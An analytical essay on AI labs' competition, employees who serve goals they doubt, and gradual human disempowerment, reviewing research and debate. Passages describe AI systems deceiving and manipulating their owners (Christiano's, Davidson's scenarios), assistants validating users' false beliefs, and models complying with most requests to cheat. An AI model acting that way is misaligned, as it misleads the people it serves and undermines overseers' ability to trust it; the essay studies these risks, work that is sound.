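| What the lab does | The other lab slows down | The other lab races |
|---|---|---|
| Slows down | 3 | 0 |
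| Races, if it cares most about winning | 4 | 1 |
| Races, if it cares most about the danger | 2 | 1 |

Both labs would rather slow down together (3 points each) than race each other (1 point each). But a lab that cares most about winning will race whatever the other does, because racing always gains it 1 point more than slowing down. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and an agreement to slow down will fail unless a lab that breaks it loses more than the 1 point it gains by racing.

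A lab that cares most about the danger prefers to slow down if its rival does too. Let *p* be the probability it assigns to its rival slowing down. Slowing down is worth 3*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so the lab slows down if *p* is above one half. It needs good evidence that its rival will slow down, but it doesn't need to be threatened with punishment for racing.

Statements like the employees' letter can help in the second case, because they may raise *p*. Two signatories gave this reason for signing. John Schulman of Thinking Machines hoped to establish common knowledge that the labs might need to coordinate. Jeff Klingner of Google thought coordination would become possible once people in every lab, and in both China and the US, saw that the others wanted it too.

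Anthropic's promise to pause if others verifiably did so fits the second case. But Favaro and Clark also wrote that the incentive to cheat quietly would be "enormous", since whoever continued could take the lead, and that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. Tech Trenches says Anthropic will never have to keep the promise, because at least one rival will always refuse. In November, Amodei asked for laws that would let authorities block the training of models falling short of safety standards. He seems to think trust and inspection would not be enough.

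### Why worried people stay

Competition can explain why a company keeps racing, but its researchers can resign, and many of them have good alternatives. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. Debt and a lack of other offers, which keep the loan seller in her job, probably explain little about why these researchers stay, though many of their alternatives are at other AI companies in the same race.

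Pay is a more plausible reason. If people stay for the money, they should be willing to sign a petition but reluctant to leave before they own their shares. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who signed the letter, resigned in September, warning that AI could kill everyone. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested. His resignation shows that not everyone stays for the money, but it doesn't show why his colleagues stayed. Anthropic's listing allows a better test. If signatories leave at a higher rate than colleagues with similar holdings once they can sell their shares, that would suggest that some of them had stayed for the money despite doubts about their jobs.

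Leaders may also gain from calling for caution. The investor David Sacks has accused Anthropic of using fear to win rules that would shut out cheaper open-source rivals, SiliconANGLE (2026) reports. That motive would explain why a company calls for regulation and keeps racing until it comes. The accusation fits less well with Amodei's November proposal, under which American states could still set stricter rules than the federal government and companies would still be liable for harm even when they followed the rules. A company that only wanted protection would probably have asked for a single lenient national standard. Still, large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones.

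Another reason to stay is the belief that somebody worse would do the job. In Schneider and colleagues' experiments, the people who minded immoral work most tended to avoid it. But someone who thinks her presence makes AI safer has a reason to join the industry because she fears it, and to choose the company she considers most careful. Anthropic has built its reputation on caution, and its staff signed at about three times the rate of OpenAI's. They may also have signed more because their chief executive did.

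Not everyone who holds this belief can be right. If Anthropic's staff stay because OpenAI would be more reckless, and OpenAI's staff stay because Anthropic would be, at least one group is mistaken. Both could be right about a third party, such as the authoritarian states that Amodei says must not build powerful AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that Anthropic wants to lead so that other companies will copy its safety practices, but its lead also pushes them to race faster. A careful lab therefore has to weigh the harm it prevents against how much it speeds up its competitors, much as a scrupulous worker compares herself with her likely replacement.

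Finally, many employees may approve of what they are building. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, but says that Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. People who think this way resemble the law associates who approve of their clients' cases but not of their hours. They endorse the goal of their work but object to its pace, so they would want a rule that binds every company but would not want to resign. The gap between what they pursue and what they endorse is much smaller than the loan seller's if slower development would make AI safe, but very large if Häggström is right that only stopping would.

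Existing polls do not show how many employees fall into each group. Anthropic's March poll covered how much people produced with AI, but not whether they approved of the speed. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for joint pauses, cites a survey in which 93 percent of 51 experts agreed that labs should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. That survey concerned a hypothetical danger and was not limited to lab employees.

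Researchers could adapt Bursztyn and colleagues' test to AI companies by asking lab employees how much of their pay they would give up for a slower pace at their own company, and how much for a slower pace at every company. Someone in a collective trap would offer little for the first and a lot for the second, while someone who approved of the current pace would offer nothing for either. The test would work better here than for the loan sellers, because most AI researchers would keep their jobs if the whole industry slowed down.

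## Whether goal drift leads to loss of human control

If enough AI researchers refused to work on their company's next model, the company would have to delay it, because building models still takes people. Loan firms, law schools and armies also depend on people to pursue their goals, even when those people reject the goals. Researchers who warn of gradual disempowerment think AI could end this dependence, and that institutions would then have much less reason to serve people.

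### Why institutions serve people at all

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, set out the argument in six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures are at present "fairly aligned", meaning that they broadly produce what people want, though nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. They stay aligned in two ways. People steer them on purpose, for example by voting or by choosing what to buy, and they also need human work and thought in order to function.
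3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and institutions may move away from what people want.
4. Where institutions already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one area can spread to others, as when companies use their wealth to shape the law.
6. If this goes far enough, people will no longer be able to command resources or influence outcomes, and may even be unable to keep themselves alive.

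All of this can happen if firms, ministries and individuals just keep choosing whatever works best for them, even if no AI system rebels and no one wants the result.

An institution's alignment is explicit when people steer it on purpose, and implicit when it serves them because it cannot run without them. Someone who buys a coffee relies on farmers, drivers and baristas who mostly work for their own benefit. They serve her because she has money, and she has money mainly because somebody needs her work. Kulveit and colleagues note that about 60 percent of American GDP has gone to labour for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. People do most of the producing and buying, so the economy largely produces what they want even though nobody designed it to.

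States also have practical reasons to look after people. Suppose a government spends $10 billion a year on schools, which raises people's wages by $50 billion. If it taxes wages at 30 percent, it gets $15 billion back, so even a ruler who cared nothing for children would keep the schools open. Now suppose AI does so much of the work that schooling raises wages by only $20 billion. The government gets back $6 billion, less than it spends, so it no longer has a financial reason to keep the schools open, though voters may still insist on it.

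Rentier states, which are funded by oil or similar revenue instead of taxes on their citizens' work, are the closest thing to a test. Kulveit and colleagues cite them as evidence that a state becomes more independent of its citizens when it needs them less. However, Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Explicit alignment, at least where it is already strong, may therefore survive when a state needs its citizens' taxes less. But Norway still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals, companies and army, so its experience is weak evidence about a country that could do without its citizens' work.

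### Whether institutions are healthy to begin with

Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" to mean the degree to which a system satisfies what people want. They say in a footnote that they are not claiming today's institutions are just or satisfy people completely. Their argument requires only that institutions have some alignment that AI could take away, so it would still work if every worker endorsed the goal of her job. Present goal drift matters mainly to their fourth claim, which is about bad rewards. For example, if a loan firm makes money from borrowers who cannot repay, an AI system that sells loans better than any person will do more damage.

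Most surveys of useless work fit this modest description of the present, since they find that a large majority of workers see some good in what they do. But there are reasons to doubt that institutions are working well. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 American policy issues from 1981 to 2002 and concluded that when most citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the citizens usually lost. The share of American adults at or below the lowest level of literacy rose from 19 percent in 2017 to 28 percent in 2023, according to the National Center for Education Statistics. Even without further changes from AI, voters and officials may already be struggling to correct an institution's course.

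If people already have little influence, that would weaken the proposed remedies more than the diagnosis. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much influence people still have, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing the revenue that AI generates, and making democracy faster and more representative. Each of these needs a public that notices a problem and a government that responds. In a country where majorities already lose most of their disputes, people would have less influence to protect and would find it harder to protect.

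The evidence that democracy is in poor health is limited, though. Gilens and Page's conclusion covers only issues on which citizens and elites disagreed, so it does not show how often people get what they want overall. A fall in literacy may make people worse at judging their government, but it does not show that they serve goals they reject. And American governments kept paying for schools and roads throughout the period, as one would expect if they needed educated workers, whether or not they followed majority opinion.

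### Three possible links

Goal drift could be an early stage of gradual disempowerment. It could also be a separate process that makes people less able to resist when AI arrives. Or it could be only an analogy, which helps people picture how an institution might escape their control but doesn't make that more likely.

Whether the two are the same process depends partly on what control is. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that people who write about losing control rarely define it. They define it as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably achieve them. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever people do, and nobody controls a fair lottery, because wanting to win does not help. To be in control, a person or group must

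- be able to set goals and revise them,
- observe what is happening, decide what to do, and act,
- have enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, and
- keep the goals of its parts in line with each other and with the whole.

By this definition, the loan seller has already lost some control, since she would like to do other work and cannot. Chin and colleagues accept results like this, and hold that the potential for losing control has existed for a long time. But they point out that whether control has been lost depends on whose control is meant and at what level. Millions of sellers could have little control over their working days while their country could still ban the loans next year.

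The answer changes under other definitions. Several definitions that Chin and colleagues review cover only the failure to constrain an AI system, so they would exclude anything that happens in a firm run by people. Charlotte Stix and colleagues, whom they also discuss, judge a loss of control by how severe it is and how long it lasts. Twenty years of selling bad loans may be a severe loss of control for the seller, but it is not a permanent one for her country if a new law could end the trade.

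Chin and colleagues mention the objection that people cannot lose control of the world because they never had it. Nobody steers the world as a whole, but people between them decide what happens to most of its land, energy and money, and no other species seriously competes with them for these things. They could lose this position even though they have never used it to carry out a common plan. This could happen without anyone deciding that it should, because each firm or ministry may have a good reason for handing a decision to AI.

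Competition may drive both goal drift and gradual disempowerment. It can reward lenders who lend to anyone, and Kulveit and colleagues expect it to reward firms and states that hand decisions to AI. But gradual disempowerment is dangerous because institutions would stop needing people. Goal drift has not had that effect, so present drift is not a mild form of disempowerment. If labour's share of American GDP has stayed near 60 percent for a century, firms still depend heavily on their workers, even if many of them dislike what they are working for.

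Drift more plausibly weakens people's ability to resist, but only some kinds do. A seller who hates pushing repeat loans knows what is wrong and may vote for a law against them or talk to a journalist. A seller who has come to judge her week by the sales board sees nothing to resist and may no longer notice what happens to borrowers. Value capture is therefore a greater danger to human control than a collective trap, although people in the trap are unhappier. Kohn and Schooler's study lends this a little support, since men whose jobs left room for judgement became more flexible thinkers. But nobody has shown that captured workers vote or organise any less than others.

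### What reluctant workers cost their employers

People who dislike a goal can slow progress toward it even while they work for it. They can ask for higher pay, as workers in industries that people consider immoral seem to do. They can also strike, leak documents, follow orders slowly or refuse them. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken this restraint, because harmful industries could easily use competent AI in place of human workers, and unions would lose their leverage.

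AI could make strikes less damaging to employers well before anyone loses her job. Suppose each loan seller brings in $800 a day and is paid $200. If the sellers strike, the firm loses a net $600 a day for each of them. Now suppose an AI system can handle the same applications and earn 70 percent as much, at negligible cost. During a strike, the firm still takes in $560 a day for each missing seller and saves her $200 wage, so it is only $40 a day worse off, a fifteenth of the earlier loss. The firm still has reason to keep her, because she brings in $240 a day more than the AI system would and costs $200.

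The same figures limit how much pay she can ask for work she is reluctant to do. If she asks for more than $240 a day to go on selling loans, the firm will let her go, and lending will continue. In Schneider and colleagues' second experiment, refusing changed nothing because the rules supplied computer workers. With AI workers, refusing could also change nothing because of the cost of computing.

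The chance of a leak depends on how many people know the secret. Suppose 500 employees know that a firm misleads its borrowers, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of telling a journalist in any year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one talks within a year is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39 percent. If AI systems do most of the work and only five people know, the chance is about 0.5 percent. Real employees influence one another, so these figures are only illustrative, but a firm with a handful of staff can keep a secret more easily than a firm with hundreds.

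Governments have the most to gain from obedient workers. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces. Those people can refuse an order, or stand aside while others overthrow the government, so rulers cannot treat them or their families too badly. If owners fully controlled an AI system, personal convictions would not lead it to challenge an order.

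People's reluctance to do harm restrains an institution more when it needs more of them. An employer with a few objectionable posts can fill them with people who hardly mind, so reluctance restrains the loan firm only modestly. A government that wants to suppress most of its population needs many helpers, including many with relatives among the people being suppressed. Human reluctance is a weak check on everyday harm but probably a much stronger one on mass repression, and AI could weaken both checks.

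Developers can train AI workers to refuse harmful tasks. But a few companies would then decide what millions of AI workers refuse, and a government might order those companies to change it. Human reluctance is harder to remove all at once because it comes from many people with different consciences. But it holds back good policies as well as bad ones. Officials who resist a reform may be protecting their bribes, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that AI could reduce that kind of corruption.

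If AI takes over selling loans, goal drift may fall. The seller might live on a public income and spend her days growing plants. Her activity would then match her values, and a survey would no longer count her as serving a goal she rejects. The firm would sell as many loans as before, or more, and she could no longer slow it down by leaving. A society could close the gap between what people do and what they endorse in this way while losing much of its influence over its institutions. A fall in goal drift would therefore be weak evidence that people are keeping control.

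### Systems that pursue what people can measure

Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019) connects loss of control to proxies. It contrasts persuading Bob to vote for Alice with helping Bob work out whether he should. Anyone can get better at persuasion by trying different messages and counting votes. Trial and error does not work for helping Bob, because no simple count shows whether Alice's election gave him the kind of society he wants. Machine learning finds effective strategies by testing huge numbers of them against a measure, so Christiano argues that it will widen the existing gap in how well people can achieve easy-to-measure and hard-to-measure goals.

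Christiano expects people to respond by building better proxies, which he thinks will work for a while. For example, somebody may notice that the police are discouraging reports of crime and change the measure. But as the systems grow more complex, people will need AI to detect the failures and repair the measures, and that AI will pursue a measurable goal of its own. Companies would end up profiting largely by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, while the police produced a false sense of security. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong. They would be getting richer for some time, and the early stages would look much like ordinary corporate lobbying.

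Neth's advice to stop pursuing a proxy once things get worse would then fail, because people would gradually lose the ability to tell that things had gotten worse.

The history of computing gives some reason to doubt that goal drift leads to loss of human control. In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented an efficient method for solving a large class of optimisation problems, and he later used it to plan his diet. The first solution included 500 gallons of vinegar. When he excluded vinegar, the next solution called for 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts he gave up and ate sensibly. People often apply a powerful new method too widely at first, notice the absurd results and stop.

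But the computer only recommended a diet, which Dantzig could check before following it. The mistake was obvious, and one person could ignore it. An AI system that sets prices or approves loans acts directly, and its mistakes may look like success on every measure its owner checks. Christiano's scenario also describes a world where AI does most of the economy's work, and early computers offer no real precedent for that.

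Measurability may not be the most important limit on AI. A country's GDP is easy to measure, but it gives a learning system at most a few hundred data points, so a goal that is easy to measure can still be hard to learn to achieve. AI might equally become strong wherever data are plentiful and stay weak elsewhere, which would cause different problems. To defend his emphasis on measurability, Christiano would have to show that AI's other weaknesses will fade as it improves, while the gap between what people measure and what they mean remains. That may be true, but AI systems could also get better at working out what people mean.

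Another researcher, Carl Shulman, doubted in the discussion under the essay that the scenario could last. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo problems such as the manipulation of social media users. If they had already lost the power to do that, he added, they would soon lose nearly all control. Christiano agreed that the stage he described might be brief, but he had focused on it because he thought it included the last moments when people could still prevent the outcome. He also expected, on balance, that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. If Shulman is right, a long, slow decline is unlikely, and most of the danger depends on how well AI systems work when people first come to rely on them.

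### Why corporations have not taken over

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) challenges the standard argument that superhuman AI would destroy humanity. She restates it with "corporation" in place of "AI system". Corporations pursue goals, and it is hard to give them exactly the goals that people want. They can do far more than any individual, and they gather power and resources. By the same reasoning, they would take control of the future and ruin it. Corporations do cause real problems, but few people think they will end humanity, so Grace concludes that the argument proves too much.

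She considers the reply that corporations are made of humans, who can restrain them somewhat, and that corporations may be less intelligent or less consistent than the AI systems people fear. She answers that anyone who relies on these differences should include them in the original argument.

Kulveit and colleagues, writing more than two years later, argue that companies and states remain tolerable because they consist of people, employ people and sell to people. If so, Grace's comparison supports their argument rather than refuting it, because a corporation staffed by AI would lack the feature that kept earlier corporations in check. But if human staff restrain companies, those with few employees for their size should behave worse than similar companies with many. Kulveit and colleagues offer no such comparison, and their evidence from rentier states concerns governments, not companies.

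Human staff may also restrain a company less than the reply suggests, because companies have some control over who works for them. The loan firm attracts people who mind the work least, ranks them, and dismisses those who sell too little. The strongest restraint may come from people outside the firm, such as borrowers who warn their friends, voters who want a limit on interest, and judges who enforce it. If so, replacing the sellers with AI would remove only part of the restraint. Corporations would become far more dangerous only if AI also weakened the influence of customers and voters.

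The analogy between corporations and AI is most useful here. It shows that powerful organisations can go a long time without taking over, even while pursuing goals most people do not share. But every corporation so far has had human workers, so we cannot learn from the analogy what corporations would do without them.

### People who own the machines but do no work

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson objects that people who lose their wages will still own capital, such as shares, buildings and computers, and so may still have an income. If AI systems earn no wages, all income comes from capital and goes to people. If AI systems do earn wages, competition may push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, since firms can quickly build more computers. Governments could also tax AI earnings at more than 50 percent and give people the money. Even without jobs,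 people would therefore still decide what the economy produces through what they buy.

This is a good reply to the claim that people as a whole must lose their economic influence, but it does not apply to everyone. The loan seller earns $60,000 a year. If she has $20,000 in a pension fund and AI raises its return to 10 percent, she receives $2,000 a year. She would need $600,000 to replace her wage. Davidson accepts that the economics point strongly towards a concentration of wealth, and he thinks a few owners, executives and officials may end up with most of the power. He objects only to the conclusion that everybody loses power.

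Even owners may see their share of the economy shrink without becoming poor. If their wealth grows by 5 percent a year while the whole economy grows by 20 percent, after 20 years they will be about 2.7 times richer, but their share of the economy will be 7 percent of what it was. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, and distinguish it from absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer afford basic necessities. Davidson would answer that owners can have AI invest their money wherever growth is fastest, so their share need not shrink.

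In an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, compared future owners of capital to the English aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution the aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, yet most of the new wealth went to others. Kings who once held absolute power became figureheads. But the aristocrats lost out to other people, who had projects of their own, and Davidson doubts that competition would push AI systems into owning capital themselves. An owner can let AI invest her money unsupervised and still keep the profits. Duvenaud admitted that he has no decisive argument against the possibility that people keep collecting a small share forever.

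Owning wealth also does not guarantee control over how it is used. In Christiano's scenario, investors still hold shares in increasingly profitable companies, but advisers manipulate them into believing that their money is changing the world. Davidson's reply assumes that AI systems tell their owners the truth, and wealth protects people much less if the systems do not.

Redistribution would help the seller, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that it could move the problem to her relationship with the state. If she lives on state payments, she badly needs the government's money but it no longer needs her taxes, so it gains power over her and loses a reason to listen to her. Duvenaud adds that people who create their own wealth can gain without hurting anyone else, while people who live on a fixed public fund have to compete for shares of it. These concerns weaken the case for relying on redistribution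 alone, but she would still need it, because without it she would have neither income nor influence.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument is hardest to make for the people at the top. Davidson struggles to see how presidents and the heads of AI companies could lose control if they had truthful AI to warn them. There are only a few of them, they deal with each other repeatedly, and AI could help them reach agreements. He thinks that all people losing power despite well-aligned AI is perhaps a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Duvenaud is much gloomier about the future as a whole, and puts the chance that humanity loses much of what it values by 2100 at 70 to 80 percent. Both figures are personal judgements about different outcomes.

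The difference may not matter much to the loan seller, who loses her influence whether it goes to AI systems or to a few hundred rich people. It matters more for what happens later, since a small group of people might share power again, or at least care whether others survive.

### Whether trade would protect people

A familiar argument in economics is that people can gain from trading with someone who is better than they are at everything. Suppose an AI system can tend 10 gardens or write 100 reports in a day, while a person can tend one garden or write one report. To tend a garden, the AI system gives up 10 reports, while the person gives up only one. If she tends a garden for the AI system's owner in exchange for five reports, she gets five times as many as she could have written herself, and the owner gives up five reports instead of 10. Both gain, and she can refuse terms that do not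 suit her. On this reasoning, trade with AI need not leave people worse off.

The argument correctly shows that she is better off trading than not trading if everything else stays the same, but it does not compare her new income with her present wage. If running the AI system costs $20 a day and firms can build as many as they like, it can tend gardens for $2 each, so nobody will pay her more than $2 a garden. She can buy ten reports with that, at 20 cents each, but she cannot pay her rent and is far poorer than when employers needed her.

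Trade also does not protect her from rising prices. She needs land, food and energy even if she never deals with an AI system. If a data centre can earn $500 a month from the plot where she grows her vegetables, and she can pay only $100, her landlord has a reason to evict her. If she owned the plot, she would be safe and could even get rich by renting it out. So her protection comes mostly from ownership and the laws that enforce it. Duvenaud expects most people to live well for a long time, because AI would make many goods and services cheap. He thinks the danger comes later, when the machine economy has grown so large that land or energy becomes scarce again. He is not sure that anyone would still respect the property of people who contribute nothing at that point.

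### Whether people would respond in time

Davidson also suggests that people can wait to act, because gradual disempowerment, unlike a sudden takeover, would happen in plain view and leave time to react. By then people would understand it much better and have advanced AI to help them, and if everyone stood to lose, everyone would have a reason to act. Kulveit and colleagues answer that competition would put anyone who acted alone at a disadvantage. A country that kept people in charge might fall behind others that did not, and within each country the companies that gained from automation would use their wealth to oppose limits on it.

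They disagree largely about how strong competition would be. Davidson thinks it would be manageable, because governments can regulate companies and only a few states lead in AI. In 2026, AI companies had difficulty agreeing on a slower pace, which is some evidence against his view. But people disagreed then about how much danger there was, and a visible loss of power might unite them.

Davidson also tries to build the best version of the argument he is criticising, and goal drift matters most there. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies, competing blocs of countries, and AI systems that are imperfectly aligned but do not seek power. People who let these systems sometimes follow their own preferences do better than people who don't. They want to think well of what they are doing, so they come to believe that it is fine for AI to use resources for its own purposes, or that nobody should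 care what happens in 20 years. They choose AI systems that play down the risk, and dismiss rigorous studies showing that those systems mislead them. A minority keep truthful systems and worry about the future, but they start fewer AI companies and fall behind, and some of them change their views to feel better about competing.

In this version, nobody forces people to give up control, and for some time they could still take it back. They don't, because competition has changed what they want. This is value capture across a whole society. Most of these people could not claim that their views changed because they learned something, since they have chosen not to find out how those views came about.

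The scenario needs several things to go wrong together. AI systems must stay somewhat misaligned for years, even though people could use them to improve alignment. Tolerating the misalignment must bring a real competitive advantage, and the beliefs that excuse it must spread faster than the objections. Nobody has tested any of these steps on a large scale. Davidson found the result more convincing than he had expected, but still less worrying than a deliberate seizure of power by people or by AI.

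He also describes a force in the other direction, which is that people whom AI exploits will visibly do badly and lose status, while those who use it well will flourish and be copied. This probably works for harms that show within a few years, such as a ruined career or a lonely life, but less well for a slow loss of influence. People who hand more and more decisions to AI may be rich, healthy and admired for decades, so their neighbours would see no reason not to copy them.

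## What studies of AI use and AI competition show so far

In Davidson's scenario, AI systems change what people believe and want, and competition rewards those who let this happen. Researchers have begun to look for early signs of both in real conversations, experiments on cheating and simulated markets. How much their results show about goal drift depends on what they measured. A person might come to want different things, which could be value capture. She might also want the same things but behave differently, or not change at all while an AI system writes something false on her behalf.

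### What people hand over to an AI assistant

Sharma and colleagues call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements do not reflect her own values, or her actions do not fit those values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might persuade her that the forest is degraded scrubland, or lead her to rank economic needs above the environment when she would not otherwise do so. Or she might see the situation clearly but, short of time, submit a comment drafted by the assistant that does not express her position.

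Having few options does not make a person "situationally" disempowered, because even a prisoner can understand his circumstances and act on his values within them. So a loan seller who is caught in a collective trap but knows exactly what she dislikes about her job might not count, though a colleague who has come to judge her week by the sales board probably would. This makes the concept closer to value capture than to a lack of alternatives.

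Conversations rarely reveal what a user values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured disempowerment potential, which is whether a given kind of conversation could distort someone's beliefs, judgements or actions. Similarly, a doctor could distort any patient's beliefs or decisions, whether or not she ever does.

They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. One Claude model filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as requests for coding help, and a more capable one rated the rest. Anthropic gives these approximate rates in its summary of the research:

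| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

In severe cases, Claude told users they were right about being under surveillance, declared their partners "toxic", or wrote their romantic messages word for word. The users had usually asked for this and seldom pushed back. Severe cases are rare, but an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

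The rates varied widely by topic. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, as did about 5 percent of those about health or about society and culture. The share was below 1 percent for software development and, according to Anthropic's chart, for education and career. People may still use AI at work to pursue goals they do not endorse. If a loan seller asked for a more persuasive pitch for repeat loans, the conversation would probably look like ordinary help with a task.

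The severe rates are also less certain than they appear in the table. Claude's ratings were within one severity level of a human's more than 95 percent of the time, but a one-level error matters when severe cases are so rare. For beliefs, if Claude had rated one in ten truly moderate conversations as severe, more than half of the "severe" cases would really be moderate.

### Signs that people changed

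Sharma and colleagues also found signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048 percent of conversations, or about one in ten of those with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs. They found signs that the user had acted against her own values in 0.018 percent of conversations, or about one in fifty of those with the same potential to distort actions. They looked for distorted value judgements too, but found no such signs.

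That last result is weak evidence about whether people's values changed. A user had to recognise the problem and mention it in the same conversation, and someone whose values had shifted would have no reason to complain. Most users who adopted false beliefs did not express regret either. The research therefore provides some evidence that people's beliefs changed and that they regretted actions, but none that their goals changed.

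The researchers studied the trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 percent. Personal topics became more common, but the share also rose within those topics.

The increase may still come from changes in who leaves ratings and why. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations a month, of which 40 are potentially disempowering and 400 contain plain mistakes. If a better model halves the mistakes and users therefore rate 200 fewer conversations, the potentially disempowering share rises from 4 to 5 percent, although the number of such conversations is still 40. Sharma and colleagues could not separate this explanation from others, such as users becoming more willing to discuss personal problems.

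Users gave a thumbs up to potentially disempowering conversations more often than to others. Ratings were below average when users seemed to have acted or judged against their own values, but this result is partly circular because the researchers used expressions of regret to identify those cases. Users who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, which is a good reason to distrust stated approval as a test of endorsement.

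If developers trained assistants only to earn good ratings, they might therefore make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model, which developers use in training to score answers roughly as human raters would. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers, had Claude generate up to 32 answers to each, and selected the one the preference model scored highest. The selected answers were disempowering about as often as Claude's answers overall. This particular model, which Anthropic had trained to favour honest and harmless answers as well as helpful ones, neither reduced the problem nor made it much worse.

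### From one conversation to a whole economy

Two of the four researchers also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. They and their colleagues suggest that people will compete with other people who use AI before they compete with independent AI systems. If those AI users act on distorted beliefs or values but win because they are faster, more of the economy's work could depart from what people value even before AI replaces them.

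This is plausible, but we cannot test it with these conversations, because nobody compared the work of people who used Claude with that of people who did not. Also, the highest rates were in conversations about relationships, where competition between firms has little to do with what people ask.

Experiments are better suited to finding changes in people, and Sharma and colleagues (ICML 2026) discuss several. Jakesch and colleagues found that people who wrote with an opinionated language model expressed different opinions in their text. Cheng and colleagues found that flattering AI made people less willing to repair a real conflict with someone else. If effects like these last and spread to people's views about their work, they would be closer to goal drift than anything in the December conversations.

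Some later work uses the same categories or asks a related question, but does not measure changes in users. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) compares the categories with the aims of an AI-literacy framework. The aims fit distorted beliefs, judgements and actions better than emotional attachment or dependence. The paper suggests that learning how AI works may make people less likely to treat it as an authority, but identifies no direct evidence for this.

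*When Empathy Misses the Goal* (Ariel and Laban, 2026) tested whether AI advice helps users reach the goals they state. Human raters scored 4,134 answers from 18 models across 230 scenarios. A model could fail by offering warmth in place of practical help, or solutions to someone who had asked for emotional support. The test took the user's goal as given, so advice that helped the loan seller reach her monthly target could pass even if she would reject that target on reflection.

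### Cheating through a machine

People may also act against their values by giving a machine a task they would be ashamed to do themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this in 13 experiments, reported in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). In the first, 597 Americans watched ten rolls of a die on a screen and received one cent for each point they reported. Honest reports earned 35 cents, while reporting ten sixes earned 60 cents.

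The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four ways of reporting:

- Of those who reported the rolls themselves, 95 percent were honest.
- Others wrote a rule telling a machine what to report for each number, and about 75 percent of them asked for honest reports.
- A third group chose one of three sets of example reports to train the machine, and about half chose the honest set.
- The last group set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". Only about 15 percent chose full accuracy.

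In a second experiment, 596 people could choose whether to delegate, and another 205 had to report the rolls themselves. About half of those with a choice delegated, and the results followed nearly the same pattern.

Köbis and colleagues suggest that a vague instruction lets people profit from cheating without explicitly asking for it. Similarly, a manager can tell staff to raise a sales figure without telling anyone to mislead a customer. The researchers also mention rental-pricing software, marketed as finding every opportunity to raise prices, that engaged in unlawful price fixing.

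The share of people who cheated with the dial probably overstates how dishonest they were. Only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so people who set it at random would have counted as honest 14 percent of the time. Someone who moved it one notch towards profit would have gained about 4 cents if the steps were even. The main result held when the researchers changed the labels and when they compared the amounts reported, so the interface probably did matter. But people may behave differently when more than 25 cents is at stake.

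The researchers assigned people to groups at random, so the groups should have had similar values on average. The first experiment therefore shows a change in behavior without a change in goals. It does not show whether people endorsed what they did, and the researchers found no clear pattern when they asked participants about moral emotions.

### Whether a machine refuses

In later experiments, people wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a human or a machine. In the die-roll task, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between those for humans and those for machines. In another task, participants earned money by sorting numbers and owed the Red Cross 35 percent of whatever income they declared. On average, they intended machines to declare 82.9 percent of the income and humans to declare 85.0 percent.

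Human and machine agents differed far more in how they responded to instructions than in the instructions they received. Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 percent of requests to cheat as much as possible, although they lost money by refusing. Machines carried out about 95 percent in the die-roll task and 60 percent in the tax task. In the die-roll task, the same gap appeared whether the requests were meant for humans or for machines, so the wording does not explain it.

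These results support Kulveit and colleagues' expectation that AI could remove some of the restraint that comes from human reluctance. The experiments may overstate that restraint, because the human agents who refused gave up only a small bonus, while an employee who refuses an order could lose her job.

The models tested were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. Newer models have since replaced all four, so their compliance rates are a poor guide to current systems. GPT-4, the oldest of the four, was the easiest to restrain with warnings, so newer models are not necessarily more likely to refuse.

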